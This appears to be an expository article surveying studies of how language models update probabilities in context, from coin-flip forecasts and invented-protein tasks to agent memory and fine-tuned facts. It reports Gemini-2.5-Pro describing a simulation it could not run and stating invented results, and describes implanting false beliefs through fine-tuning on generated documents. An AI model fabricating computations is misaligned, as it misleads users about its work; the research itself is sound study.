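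The wording of the question cannot account for all the errors, though. The researchers gave the 3-billion-weight Qwen model the same kind of flips in batches of different sizes. Its average error was 0.26 with one flip per message, 0.15 with ten, and 0.18 with all 100 in a single message. Dividing the evidence into messages differently should make no difference to a Bayesian. The gap between a conversation and a single prompt was smaller in the larger models.

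### Inferring a viewer's taste

In the second BayesBench task, the model infers a person's taste in films instead of a coin's bias. Samanta and colleagues fitted four types of viewer to MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. One type, 12% of viewers, likes crime films and thrillers, and another, 42%, prefers documentaries and classics. The prompt gave each type's share of viewers and its average rating for 50 films, with labels in place of titles so that the model couldn't use what it knew about the films. The model then saw one person's ratings, one at a time, and had to identify the person's type and predict their rating of another film. Predicting the rating calls for a posterior predictive, averaged over the four types.

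The table gives the average total variation distance from the Bayesian answer:

| Model | Error on the viewer's type | Error on the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.614 | 0.281 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.613 | 0.367 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.558 | 0.498 |
| Llama 8B | 0.619 | 0.397 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.514 | 0.565 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.473 | 0.657 |
| Llama 70B | 0.454 | 0.530 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type, but their rating forecasts were mostly further from the Bayesian forecasts. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as a gap between inferring a hidden variable and using it, similar to the gap in Wu's example of two systems with the same posterior. Some error was unavoidable because the Bayesian calculation used each type's full distribution of ratings, while the models saw only averages.

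The right-hand column probably overstates the decline, because the question again had a one-letter answer. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20. A model with no information that gives each rating 0.20 has an error of 0.25. A model that puts all its probability on four stars, the most likely rating, has an error of 0.60. So a small model could score better just by spreading its probability more evenly.

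Another result is more convincing evidence that the models didn't fully use what they had inferred. When the researchers added a sentence naming the type to which the model itself had assigned the highest probability, rating predictions improved modestly for several models, but not all. A model already using its inference should have gained little from having it restated.

### Probabilities stated together and apart

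In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal at the University of Oxford tested newer models, several of them with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They first checked whether a model's stated probabilities could all belong to one distribution. If they can't, the model is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by its stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss.

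The questions came from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark that covers politics, the economy and other topics. Ten scenarios tested each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one, a stricter version of an event can't be more probable than a looser version, and two wordings of the same event must receive the same probability. In separate conversations, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would hold at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that Russia would hold at least 75%.

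When each question had its own conversation, the three models tested broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro's failures fell to 10% and Gemma-4-31B's to one scenario in 30. Qwen-2.5-32B also improved markedly.

Filbry and colleagues applied a strict standard, counting any deviation as a failure even though the models' answers included some random variation. Each scenario for the second rule had six thresholds, so 15 pairs could be in the wrong order. At least one pair of wordings treated as equivalent was not, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen-2.5-32B's answers of 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down are therefore coherent, though the researchers list them as a violation.

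If a model has just answered 35% in a conversation, it can use that answer to give 65% for the opposite. This makes coherence much easier, but the 35% may still be a poor forecast. Coherence within one conversation was enough for the researchers' purposes, because in their next tests the model received all the evidence and gave its whole posterior in the same context.

### Twenty Questions

One of these tests was the game Twenty Questions, with 40 animals. The model listed candidate animals and asked a yes-or-no question. After each reply, it rated how well every candidate fitted all the replies so far. The researchers scaled these ratings to add up to one and treated the result as the model's posterior.

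No outside source gives the probability of a "yes" to "Does it swim?" for every animal, so Filbry and colleagues used the model's own probabilities. For each candidate, they collected the model's probability of each reply and multiplied these together, as Bayes' rule requires. This part of the study is therefore a consistency test, like that of Chen and colleagues.

Suppose a model gives each of the three replies so far a probability of 0.9 if the animal is an otter and 0.5 if it is a bear. The products are 0.729 and 0.125, so with equal priors, the otter's posterior is 0.85. If the same model instead rates the overall fit of the replies at 0.9 for the otter and 0.5 for the bear, its stated posterior for the otter is only 0.64, because it hasn't accumulated the evidence from each reply.

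To see how much such errors matter, the researchers also ran a Bayesian agent that updates exactly and always asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. They then compared how much probability the agent and the model gave to the true animal. A model with poor beliefs also chooses poor questions, so the gap reflects both problems.

Without reasoning, all five models tested (Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B) fell more than 30 percentage points behind the Bayesian agent, and the weakest hardly ever found the animal. Only the last three support reasoning, and it helped each of them substantially. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

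Part of that improvement may come from a change in measurement. The researchers read the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for models without reasoning, but asked the reasoning models to write their probabilities as numbers. The other test does not have this flaw, because every model wrote its answers as numbers.

### Invented proteins

That test, ProteinWorld, has a correct posterior that doesn't depend on the model's own estimates. Each of its five worlds contains eight classes of invented protein with eight attributes, and six experiments for telling the classes apart. The names are fictional and a program sets the numbers at random, so a model can't recall the answers from its training text. The prompt contains the prior and the distribution of every attribute in every class. Each class was the hidden protein once in each world, making 40 runs of six experiments each.

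In the simple version, an experiment reveals one attribute exactly. Every attribute has a normal distribution within each class, so the likelihood of a measurement y is

p(y | class) = exp[−(y − μ)² / 2σ²] / √(2πσ²)

where μ and σ² are the attribute's mean and variance in that class. A model has to work out this value for every class before it can apply Bayes' rule.

Filbry and colleagues give a small example with four classes and equal priors. An experiment measures an attribute called the helix-torsion index at −1.47. The last two columns contain the posteriors stated by Gemma-4-31B:

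| Protein | Mean | Variance | Likelihood | Correct posterior | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.78 | 0.43 | 0.354 | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.033 |
| Thalassogen | 1.23 | 0.21 | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cryovitin | −0.12 | 0.02 | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without reasoning, the model chose the correct protein and ruled out Cryovitin, whose mean is closer to the measurement than Nebulase's but whose variance is far too small to produce that measurement. But it gave odds of less than 2 to 1 for Xylocorein over Nebulase, when the correct odds are 29 to 1. The researchers found that, without reasoning, the stronger models often ranked the classes correctly but gave them the wrong probabilities. The weaker models did hardly better than chance. As in Twenty Questions,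 all five models fell more than 30 percentage points behind the Bayesian agent.

With reasoning, the three newer models' KL divergence from the correct posterior stayed close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the Bayesian agent throughout. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models listed the classes, calculated each likelihood and normalized the results. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or came from models that reached their token limit before finishing. Models that already had the correct posterior often wasted thousands more tokens checking it.

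### A posterior with no formula

In the hard version, the attributes influence one another in non-linear ways, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several of them. The likelihood is then an average over every possible combination of attributes:

p(y | class) = ∫ p(y | attributes) × p(attributes | class) d(attributes)

This integral has no exact formula, so the researchers estimated it by Monte Carlo simulation. They drew 30,000 random sets of attributes for each class and averaged the likelihood over them.

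They tested Gemini-2.5-Pro on this version, with and without a tool for running Python code. The following posteriors come from an example with four classes and two experiments:

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with simulation forbidden | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
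| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Using reasoning alone, the model set up the problem correctly, noted that the integral had no exact solution and proposed estimating it by Monte Carlo simulation. It then described drawing the samples, which it could not do, and reported results as if it had. These results gave one protein a probability of 85%, when the correct value was 26%.

When the researchers added an instruction not to simulate, the model reasoned from the attributes' averages, neglected their spread, and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the right one. Wrongly ruling out a candidate is the most damaging kind of error in a series of experiments, because Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by a likelihood, so no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. The researchers chose a form of KL divergence that penalizes this error heavily, and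 replaced each zero with one in a million to avoid dividing by zero. With that replacement, the zero for Somatoplexin alone adds about 3.3 to the divergence, compared with about 0.3 for Gemma's entire error without reasoning in the previous example.

With the code tool, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein, and its answers came within 0.014 of the reference. Across all runs, Gemini's results were also close to the Bayesian agent's.

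The poor accuracy without code was measured across those runs, but the evidence for invented simulations comes from worked examples, which do not show how often models invent them. For Gemini, only a summary of the reasoning was available, because Google does not release the full text. Models did not always invent results. On the same kind of problem, Gemma-4-31B wrote that it could not run code and made a rough numerical estimate instead.

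BED-LLM, an earlier system for Twenty Questions, asks a language model only for the probability of each reply and uses ordinary software to do the updating. Filbry and colleagues found that a reasoning model with a simple prompt now identifies the animal about as often as the same model inside BED-LLM. They suggest that such systems may no longer need to restrict the model so tightly. However, they compared only how often the guesses were correct, which does not establish that the model's probabilities during the game were equally good.

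### Working out an update and making one

Gemma-4-31B gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 in one mode and 0.967 in the other, with the same weights and evidence, so its error without reasoning did not come from a lack of knowledge about Bayes' rule. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to predict each token, and a model that has to answer at once must fit the whole calculation into very few passes. In reasoning mode, it can write down one likelihood and use it in later steps.

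The argument that training on prediction favours Bayesian forecasts is about *implicit updating*, the change that new context makes to a prediction without any written calculation. Success in reasoning mode is not direct evidence for that argument, because a model could learn Bayes' rule from textbooks and apply it when a prompt looks like a probability exercise. ProteinWorld prompts look like one because they contain a prior, a list of means and variances, and a request for a posterior. When a user mentions in passing that a favourite restaurant has a new chef, the prompt contains no likelihoods, and the model may not calculate anything.

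The failures without reasoning don't refute the argument either. People surely rarely write out an exact posterior for eight normal distributions without showing any working, so training barely penalises a model that can't do it. Coin flips are a fairer test of implicit updating, and the results there depend on the model and the question. Further training may also help. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), a model trained on a Bayesian program's answers came close to Bayesian behaviour when recommending flights.

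The two kinds of updating partly overlap. In Twenty Questions, a reasoning model still has to estimate the probability that a given animal swims, and written arithmetic can't correct a bad estimate. Chen and colleagues found that an exact calculation from a model's own faulty likelihoods can perform worse than a rough judgment. So far, reasoning has brought models closest to the correct posterior on tasks that supplied every number they needed.

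The studies also measured belief in different ways. Suppose a model is certain that a coin has a 0.75 chance of heads. It should give "heads" a probability of 0.75 as the next word in a record of flips, and it should write 75% when asked for the chance of heads. But when asked to choose the more likely result, it can correctly put nearly all its probability on the letter for heads. A researcher who treated all three as the model's belief would wrongly find a large inconsistency. None of the three answers shows how firmly the model holds the belief. To measure that, a researcher has to see how the answer changes with further evidence.

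### Newer models on everyday evidence

The models in these comparisons were less capable than the best ones of late 2026. Gupta and colleagues and BayesBench used models from 2024 or earlier. Filbry and colleagues used open models with at most about 35 billion weights, plus Gemini-2.5-Pro, from 2025. Stronger models in reasoning mode would probably have little trouble with the simple version of ProteinWorld. How well they update without reasoning is harder to guess, because larger models overshot in the coin task.

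Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested more recent models, including gpt-6.1-sol, claude-sonnet-5.5 and gemini-3.8-flash, on everyday inferences that have no calculable posterior. For example, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest that it has rained, until one learns of a water-splashing festival nearby. Human annotators had marked each new sentence as making a conclusion more or less likely. Jhang asked the models for the conclusion's probability with and without the new sentence, in separate calls.

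In all 15 set-ups, each a model run in a particular way, the probabilities moved an average of 16 to 29 percentage points in the marked direction. In 13 of them, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller when the new sentence began "Someone said that" rather than "Here is something else you learned". A Bayesian would also give hearsay less weight, but in the seven set-ups where Jhang reports this, hearsay made the models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which lower reliability alone does not justify.

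The answer format also affected the results. When Jhang asked for five possible estimates with weights and averaged them, the models gave fewer answers at the ends of the scale than when asked for a single number. The change in average movement ranged from a drop of 13.7 points to a rise of 0.5, depending on the set-up. The annotators had marked only the direction of each update, so Jhang makes no claim about which format comes closer to the correct size of update.

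## Experiments in which the evidence changes partway

Tests that use a coin with a fixed bias compare a model's forecasts with those of a Bayesian who knows that the bias never changes. In other settings, a source of evidence may change without notice, so the correct response to a surprising result depends on how likely a change was beforehand.

### When the coin may have changed

Suppose a coin lands heads 32 times in 64 flips, and then 12 times in the next 16. A Bayesian with a uniform prior who is certain the coin stayed the same pools all 80 flips and forecasts heads with probability 45/82, or 0.549. One who is certain somebody swapped the coin after flip 64 uses only the last 16 flips and forecasts 13/18, or 0.722.

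Now suppose a swap at that point has a prior probability of 10%. The evidence about the swap is the number of heads in the last 16 flips. If there was a swap, and the new coin's bias could equally well be anything, every count from 0 to 16 is equally likely, so 12 heads has a probability of 1/17, or 0.059. If there was no swap, the first 64 flips make a bias near one half likely, and the probability of 12 heads is

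1,820 × B(45, 37) / B(33, 33) = 0.037

where 1,820 is the number of orders in which 12 heads and 4 tails can fall, and B(a, b) stands for (a − 1)! (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!. The data therefore favour a swap by 0.059 to 0.037, or about 1.6 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 1.6 to 9, a probability of 0.15. The forecast weights the two answers accordingly:

0.15 × 0.722 + 0.85 × 0.549 = 0.575

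The table repeats the calculation for other priors, and for a more extreme run of 16 heads in 16 flips.

| Prior probability of a swap | Posterior, 12 heads in 16 | Forecast | Posterior, 16 heads in 16 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.598 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.575 | 0.99 | 0.941 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.655 | 0.999 | 0.944 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.722 | 1 | 0.944 |

With a 10% prior, the correct forecast moves only from 0.50 to 0.575 after 12 heads in 16, because a fair coin sometimes produces such runs. Someone who knew about the swap would think the system had failed to update. But after 16 heads in a row, the same prior gives a forecast of 0.94. Slow updating can therefore be correct, and a system that applies Bayes' rule perfectly can appear not to update if its assumption about change is wrong.

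In the example, the coin can change at only one moment. If it could change after any flip, and more than once, there would be 2⁷⁹ ways to divide 80 flips into segments, and a Bayesian would have to average over all of them.

### Networks trained on switching coins

Mathematicians have found shortcuts that compute this average exactly for some priors over the timing of changes. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, used two of these shortcuts to test whether small networks can learn to handle unannounced changes. They generated sequences of zeros and ones in segments with unmarked boundaries, each with its own fixed chance of a one. As in the other experiments on small networks, they trained the networks on the logarithmic penalty and then froze the weights.

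One of the exact methods, Partition Tree Weighting, assumes that a sequence has a change at its midpoint with probability 1/2. If it does, each half has a change at its own midpoint with probability 1/2, and so on. In a sequence of 256 symbols, a change after symbol 128 has probability 1/2, while a change after symbol 100 has probability 1/64, because a boundary there requires six successive splits. The other method, which the paper calls LIN, gives some weight to every possible division and so has a different prior.

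Genewein and colleagues measured each forecaster's average regret over 10,000 test sequences drawn from the tree-shaped prior. Regret is the extra penalty compared with a forecaster who knows every boundary and every segment's true bias. No real forecaster can bring it to zero, since it takes a few symbols to notice a change and more to learn the new bias. An LSTM trained on such sequences matched the exact method for that prior. LIN, which is also designed for changing sources, did slightly worse because its assumptions about timing were wrong for these sequences. So the LSTM had apparently learned the particular pattern of changes in its training data as well as a general tendency to forget older data. Genewein and colleagues report that transformers and simpler recurrent networks also came close to the exact predictors.

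They also prove that a forecaster with no memory of earlier symbols cannot match the Bayesian one, however flexible it is otherwise. If a network can read the history, the formula it learns in training can include a rule for when to stop relying on old evidence.

One reason to study sources that change partway is that documents often switch topic without warning. A language model may therefore have learned to expect changes in its context, but nobody knows how often it expects them or which signs of a change it has learned to recognise.

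### A list of numbers whose average jumps

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, a comma-separated list of whole numbers whose mean changed abruptly once. The first 1,000 numbers came from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean then rose to 700, while the standard deviation stayed the same. The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could read its full forecast for the next number from its token probabilities.

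After the switch, the mean of the forecast moved quickly to 700. The spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. If commas count as tokens, that is about 150 numbers, not much more than the roughly 100 the model needs to match the distribution at the start of a list.

In an appendix, the researchers compare this response with an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. After n₁ numbers from the old distribution and n₂ from the new one, this observer's forecast has roughly

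mean = (300n₁ + 700n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

standard deviation = √[100² + 400² × n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)²]

After 100 new numbers, the observer's mean is 336 and its standard deviation is 152. After 1,000, the mean has only reached 500. The language model adapted far faster, and Sarfati and colleagues conclude that it does not behave like an ideal Bayesian observer under standard assumptions.

The standard assumptions rule out a change, though, so the comparison mainly shows that the model's predictions do not follow them. Under the old distribution, 700 has a probability of about 1.3 in a million. If every number from 0 to 999 were equally likely after a change, the probability would be 1 in 1,000, about 750 times as high. Two such numbers in a row would convince an observer that a change had happened, even if the observer had given a change at that point a prior probability of only 1 in 1,000. Under Bayes'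 rule, anyone who thought a change possible should move quickly to 700.

It is less clear whether the model detected a change or just discounted old numbers. The rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin forecasts discounts old evidence in this way. The mean settled before the spread, but gradual discounting would also produce that order. If old numbers still made up 5% of the forecast, the mean would be 680, which is nearly right, but the standard deviation would be 133, a third too large.

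A longer experiment gives better evidence. Sarfati and colleagues alternated the mean between 300 and 700 in ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, and the model responded faster to later switches than to early ones. If it discounted older numbers at a fixed rate, it would respond at the same speed every time. A Bayesian who was unsure how often the mean changes would respond faster over time, because each switch makes further switches more probable and a mean that has occurred before is easier to recognise. They call this early evidence that the model picks up the larger pattern.

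They also tracked the change in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for a token. Activations for forecasts with the same spread but different means lay along a smooth curve, from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. After the switch, the activations passed through a region that corresponds to wide, uncertain forecasts before settling at the 700 end. If they had followed the curve, the model would have forecast 400, then 500, then 600 with equal confidence. On later switches, the path between the two ends was more direct.

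### Belief content and evidence weight

The list of numbers came with no information about whether its source could change. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models that a coin's chance of heads was unknown but fixed, and measured how firmly they held their inferences. From a uniform prior, 1 head in 2 flips and 20 heads in 40 both give a forecast of 0.5. One more head raises the forecast to 0.60 after the two flips, but only to 0.51 after the forty. The researchers therefore distinguish a belief's content, its present forecast, from its evidence weight.

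To measure the weight, suppose the old evidence is n flips with a proportion π of heads, followed by m new flips with a proportion κ. A Bayesian with a uniform prior then forecasts

(1 + nπ + mκ) / (n + m + 2)

This forecast changes by a = n/(n + m + 2) for each unit of π, and by S = m/(n + m + 2) for each unit of κ. Dividing one by the other removes everything except the two amounts of evidence:

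w = m × a / S = n

To find a model's *a* and *S*, Li and colleagues vary π and κ, record the model's forecasts, and fit a straight line to them. With 64 old flips and 16 new ones, a Bayesian has *a* = 0.78 and *S* = 0.195, which gives a weight of 64. If a model has *a* = 0.55 and *S* = 0.35, its weight is 25, so it responds to new flips as if it had seen only 25 old ones.

The ratio also removes one problem with comparing answer formats. If a format halves every movement in a model's answers, it halves both *a* and *S*, so the weight stays the same. The ratio would not correct for a format that distorts high and low probabilities by different amounts.

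The researchers tested nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion weights. Some prompts showed the old flips one by one, as a record, and others gave only a summary, such as the number of heads and tails in 64 flips. For a fixed coin these are the same evidence. The models answered without written reasoning, either by giving the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or by stating the probability of heads on the next toss. The correct weight for every entry in this table is 64:

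| Model | Expected count: record | Expected count: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
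| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every model gave a record of 64 flips too little weight, counting it as only 20 to 53 observations. A summary of the flips counted as anywhere from 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest, but when asked about the next toss, they did give the record and the summary similar weights.

Li and colleagues also ran a simpler check that does not depend on the formula. They picked out records and summaries of 64 flips that had led a model to nearly the same next-toss estimate, then added the same 16 flips to both. They compared the model's estimate when 12 of the new flips were heads with its estimate when 4 were. A Bayesian's two estimates would differ by 0.098. Qwen3-8B's differed by 0.12 after a record and 0.26 after a summary, while Qwen3.8-27B's differed by 0.11 after a record and 0.04 after a summary. Records and summaries had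 different effects in five of the six models with 8 to 32 billion weights, which a test that compared only the estimates before the new flips would have missed.

### What the weight depends on

The amount of evidence stated in a summary often made surprisingly little difference. When the stated total rose from 8 flips to 64, the correct weight rose eightfold, but the measured weight in the three smallest models changed by a factor of only 0.7 to 3.5. These models used the proportion in the summary and largely ignored the number of flips. Qwen3.8-27B made the opposite error under the expected-count question, where its weight grew fifteenfold.

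Layout also affected how strongly the models responded to new evidence. Li and colleagues showed them 64 coin flips followed by 16 new ones, then measured the probability they gave to heads as the next item in the text. When the new flips were on a separate line, labelled as new observations of the same coin, Qwen3-8B's forecast responded to them with a slope of 0.71, far above the Bayesian 0.20. When the same flips continued the old line, the slope was 0.08. Llama-3.1-8B's slope fell from 0.36 to zero between the same two layouts.

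Part of this might be reasonable for a Bayesian who allowed for the coin's bias to change. Such a Bayesian could take a line break as a sign of a change, and would not treat a record and its counts as identical evidence, because only the record shows whether the proportion of heads was steady over time. But this can't explain why the wording of the question changes the weight given to the evidence. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave the same summary the weight of 128 observations under one question and 42 under the other.

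Other prompts gave a source's report of the coin's bias instead of flips, and said how often the source had been right before, either 95% or 55% of the time. A Bayesian would discount the less reliable source from the start, and would drop either report if the flips clearly contradicted it. Of the six models tested this way with the expected-count question, only Qwen3-32B did both. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the reported figure at all under that question, but gave it the weight of 54 observations when asked about the next toss. When told to assume a particular bias, no model revised it under the expected-count question, which is correct because such an instruction is not evidence.

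### Counting before answering

When models reasoned in writing, it made almost no difference whether they saw the evidence as a record or as a summary. The three models that Li and colleagues tested this way gave 64 observations a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Without written reasoning, the same models gave them a weight of 17 to 30 as a record and 16 to 107 as a summary.

In their reasoning texts, the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones in 94% to 99% of cases, and computed a proportion from the total. If they miscounted, they carried the mistake into the answer. In 183 texts where Qwen3.8-27B's written count and the true count led to different answers, it gave the answer implied by its own count 179 times. Counting also took more tokens than using a summary. After a record of 64 flips and a further 16, the models typically used between about 1,900 and 11,000 tokens,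 more than twice as many as after a summary. When given a source's report, which contains no count to add, the models used different rules. Some ignored the report, and others averaged it with the flips.

Li and colleagues also tested three recent commercial models with a shorter format. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, gave 64 flips a weight of 66 whether they were presented as a record or a summary. Gemini 4 Argon came close, with weights of 58 to 64. Its reasoning was switched off, though it still used some reasoning tokens on 5% of prompts. GPT-6 Sol, also with reasoning off, gave a record a weight of 67 to 72 but a summary only 39 to 49. The finding that larger models do no better therefore applies to the nine open models but not to every current model. The developers don't disclose how these systems compute their replies, so outsiders can't tell what causes the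 difference.

Li and colleagues propose that the open models store no running count of the evidence, and that they recover what they can from the text by attending to it again for each answer. They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by hiding the first 48 of 64 flips from everything that came after the record. The model had processed the later flips with the earlier ones in view, so a stored count could have survived. With the early flips hidden, the forecast depended on the record only 34% as much as before, and the weight fell to 29% of its former value. The researchers acknowledge that this fits their account but doesn't rule out a separate store of weight.

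They also used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's activations to push its forecast in a chosen direction. In the two 8-billion-weight models, a brief push produced the same forecast as a real record of flips. Sixteen new flips then removed most of the push's effect, whereas over 40% of a real record's effect remained. An unrelated passage of the same length left the pushed forecast in place, so the new evidence had undone it, not just the extra text. This would be expected if the model re-read the earlier text, which contained no flips supporting the pushed forecast. But in Qwen3.8-27B, the pushed forecast survived new flips at least as well as one based on a real record. This may be because three quarters of that model's layers carry forward a summary of earlier text instead of attending to it again, but the model differs from the other two in other ways. Re-reading therefore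 seems to be a good explanation for some models but remains unproven for the rest.

### Memory summaries

Programs built on language models often replace a long history with a short note to save space. Suppose a travel assistant's note records that a customer chose a window seat on 48 of 64 flights, and she then chooses one on only 4 of the next 16. If her habits are fixed, the probability that she chooses a window seat next time is about 0.65. A model that treated the note as worth 9 observations would estimate 0.43, and one that treated it as worth 151 would estimate 0.70. These are the lowest and highest weights that the open models gave to summaries of 64 coin flips.

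Because the error can go in either direction, a developer can't fix it by multiplying every summary's weight by a constant. A note such as "usually prefers a window seat" is worse, since no reader could recover the weight from it. Li and colleagues recommend that summaries preserve the weight of a belief along with its content. They add that stating the count helps only if the model calculates with it. They did not test memory products, where notes are rarely as tidy as counts of heads and tails.

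Even a correct count is not enough if the customer's habits can change. In the coin example, 32 heads in 64 flips followed by 12 in 16 adds up to 44 in 80. A note with only that total leads to a forecast of 0.549, and the probability of a swap can't be calculated from it later because it doesn't show when the heads occurred. Separate counts for different periods would keep that information with little extra effort.

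### Stale evidence in agents

An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions, such as calling a tool or opening a web page, and receives the results. Researchers use the term in-context reinforcement learning when the agent's choices improve because its context contains earlier actions and their results, while the model's weights stay the same. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys what happens when the agent's surroundings change while it is still using that context.

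They describe many such agents as approximating Bayesian updating over possible tasks, a calculation that assumes the task stays the same throughout. Suppose a tool has worked 45 times out of 50, and then fails five times in a row after an update. An agent that pools all 55 results puts the chance that the next call will work at 81%, so it keeps calling the tool. A Bayesian who had allowed a 1% chance that the update would change the tool's reliability would now put the probability that it had at 96%, and the chance of success at about 17%.

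Run and Ding therefore count a piece of context as valid if the agent does better with it than without it under present conditions. By this standard, old evidence can still be valid, because earlier conditions may return. Recent evidence can also be invalid. If the goal changes, a recent and highly successful sequence of actions can become a misleading example. If a software update changes what a command does, the record may describe an action that the command no longer performs.

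The best way to manage memory depends on the kind of change. After an abrupt, permanent change, an agent should quickly stop using the old record. During gradual drift, it should give more weight to recent results. If conditions recur, it should keep old records and retrieve them when they apply. An agent that remembers only recent events would pass a test with permanent changes, and one that keeps everything might pass a test with no changes. Run and Ding recommend testing each memory method on at least one case where the agent should discard old context and one where it should recover it.

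According to the survey, most evaluations measure average performance or success on new tasks, which can hide poor adaptation. An agent can do well for long stretches and still fail badly after every change. Recovery time measures adaptation more directly. It is the number of steps after a change until the agent's average reward returns to a chosen fraction of what the best policy for the new conditions would earn. Evaluators also have to specify how the agent could detect the change. If a message announces it, success mainly shows that the agent can follow instructions.

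An agent's choices also determine what evidence it gets, which isn't true of a forecaster watching coin flips. Once the agent in the example stops calling the broken tool, it gets no new results. If somebody repairs the tool later, the agent's estimate will stay low unless it occasionally tries the tool again.

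## New context against trained-in facts

Researchers can calculate the correct forecast for a coin when they set its prior and likelihoods. They can't do this for most of what a model learned in training, such as who runs a company or how hot an oven should be for a cake, because nobody knows how strongly the weights favour the old fact or how reliable a contradicting document is. But the model's answers should still change more in response to a reliable source than an unreliable one, and hardly at all in response to a claim that comes with a warning that it is false. Researchers can test for both.

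### Reading a fact and being trained on it

A user or developer can give a model a changed fact by putting it in the context, which affects only that conversation and leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small collection of texts containing the fact. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects every later conversation until someone trains the model again. But the fine-tuned model no longer has the texts in its context, so it can't check who wrote them or what reservations the writers had.

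The two routes also differ in what a model can infer from the fact. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts by each route. One dataset described fictional celebrities, some always named before their description and others named both before and after it. The test gave the description of a celebrity from the first group and asked the model to choose among four names. With the whole dataset in context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning it was almost never right, although guessing would have scored 25%, because it always preferred names that had followed a description in training. The advantage of context was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

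"Femp are more dangerous than glon" and "glon are less dangerous than femp" state the same fact, so a coherent forecaster gives them the same probability. If fine-tuning raises the probability of only one, it has made a sentence more likely without conditionalizing on the fact. Fine-tuning does not have to fail this way. Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the facts in context, then added those inferences to the training texts. In many of the tests, fine-tuning on the expanded texts worked at least as well as giving the model the facts in context.

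Varied training texts also helped in an experiment on false claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that all treated one false claim as true. They did this separately for 24 claims, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F. For comparison, they had Claude write 20 highly persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. Both methods led the model to apply the claim in indirectly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

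### How firmly a model holds the new fact

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models would keep the claim when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the claim, while the fine-tuned model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model of it. Fine-tuning worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model fine-tuned on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

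Slocum and colleagues count persistence as success because they want to know whether developers can implant a belief. But the prompted model may have updated better. A prompt is one source against everything the model learned in training, and a model should abandon a false claim when given good arguments against it. Fine-tuning gave the claim a high evidence weight, which also made the model resist correct arguments.

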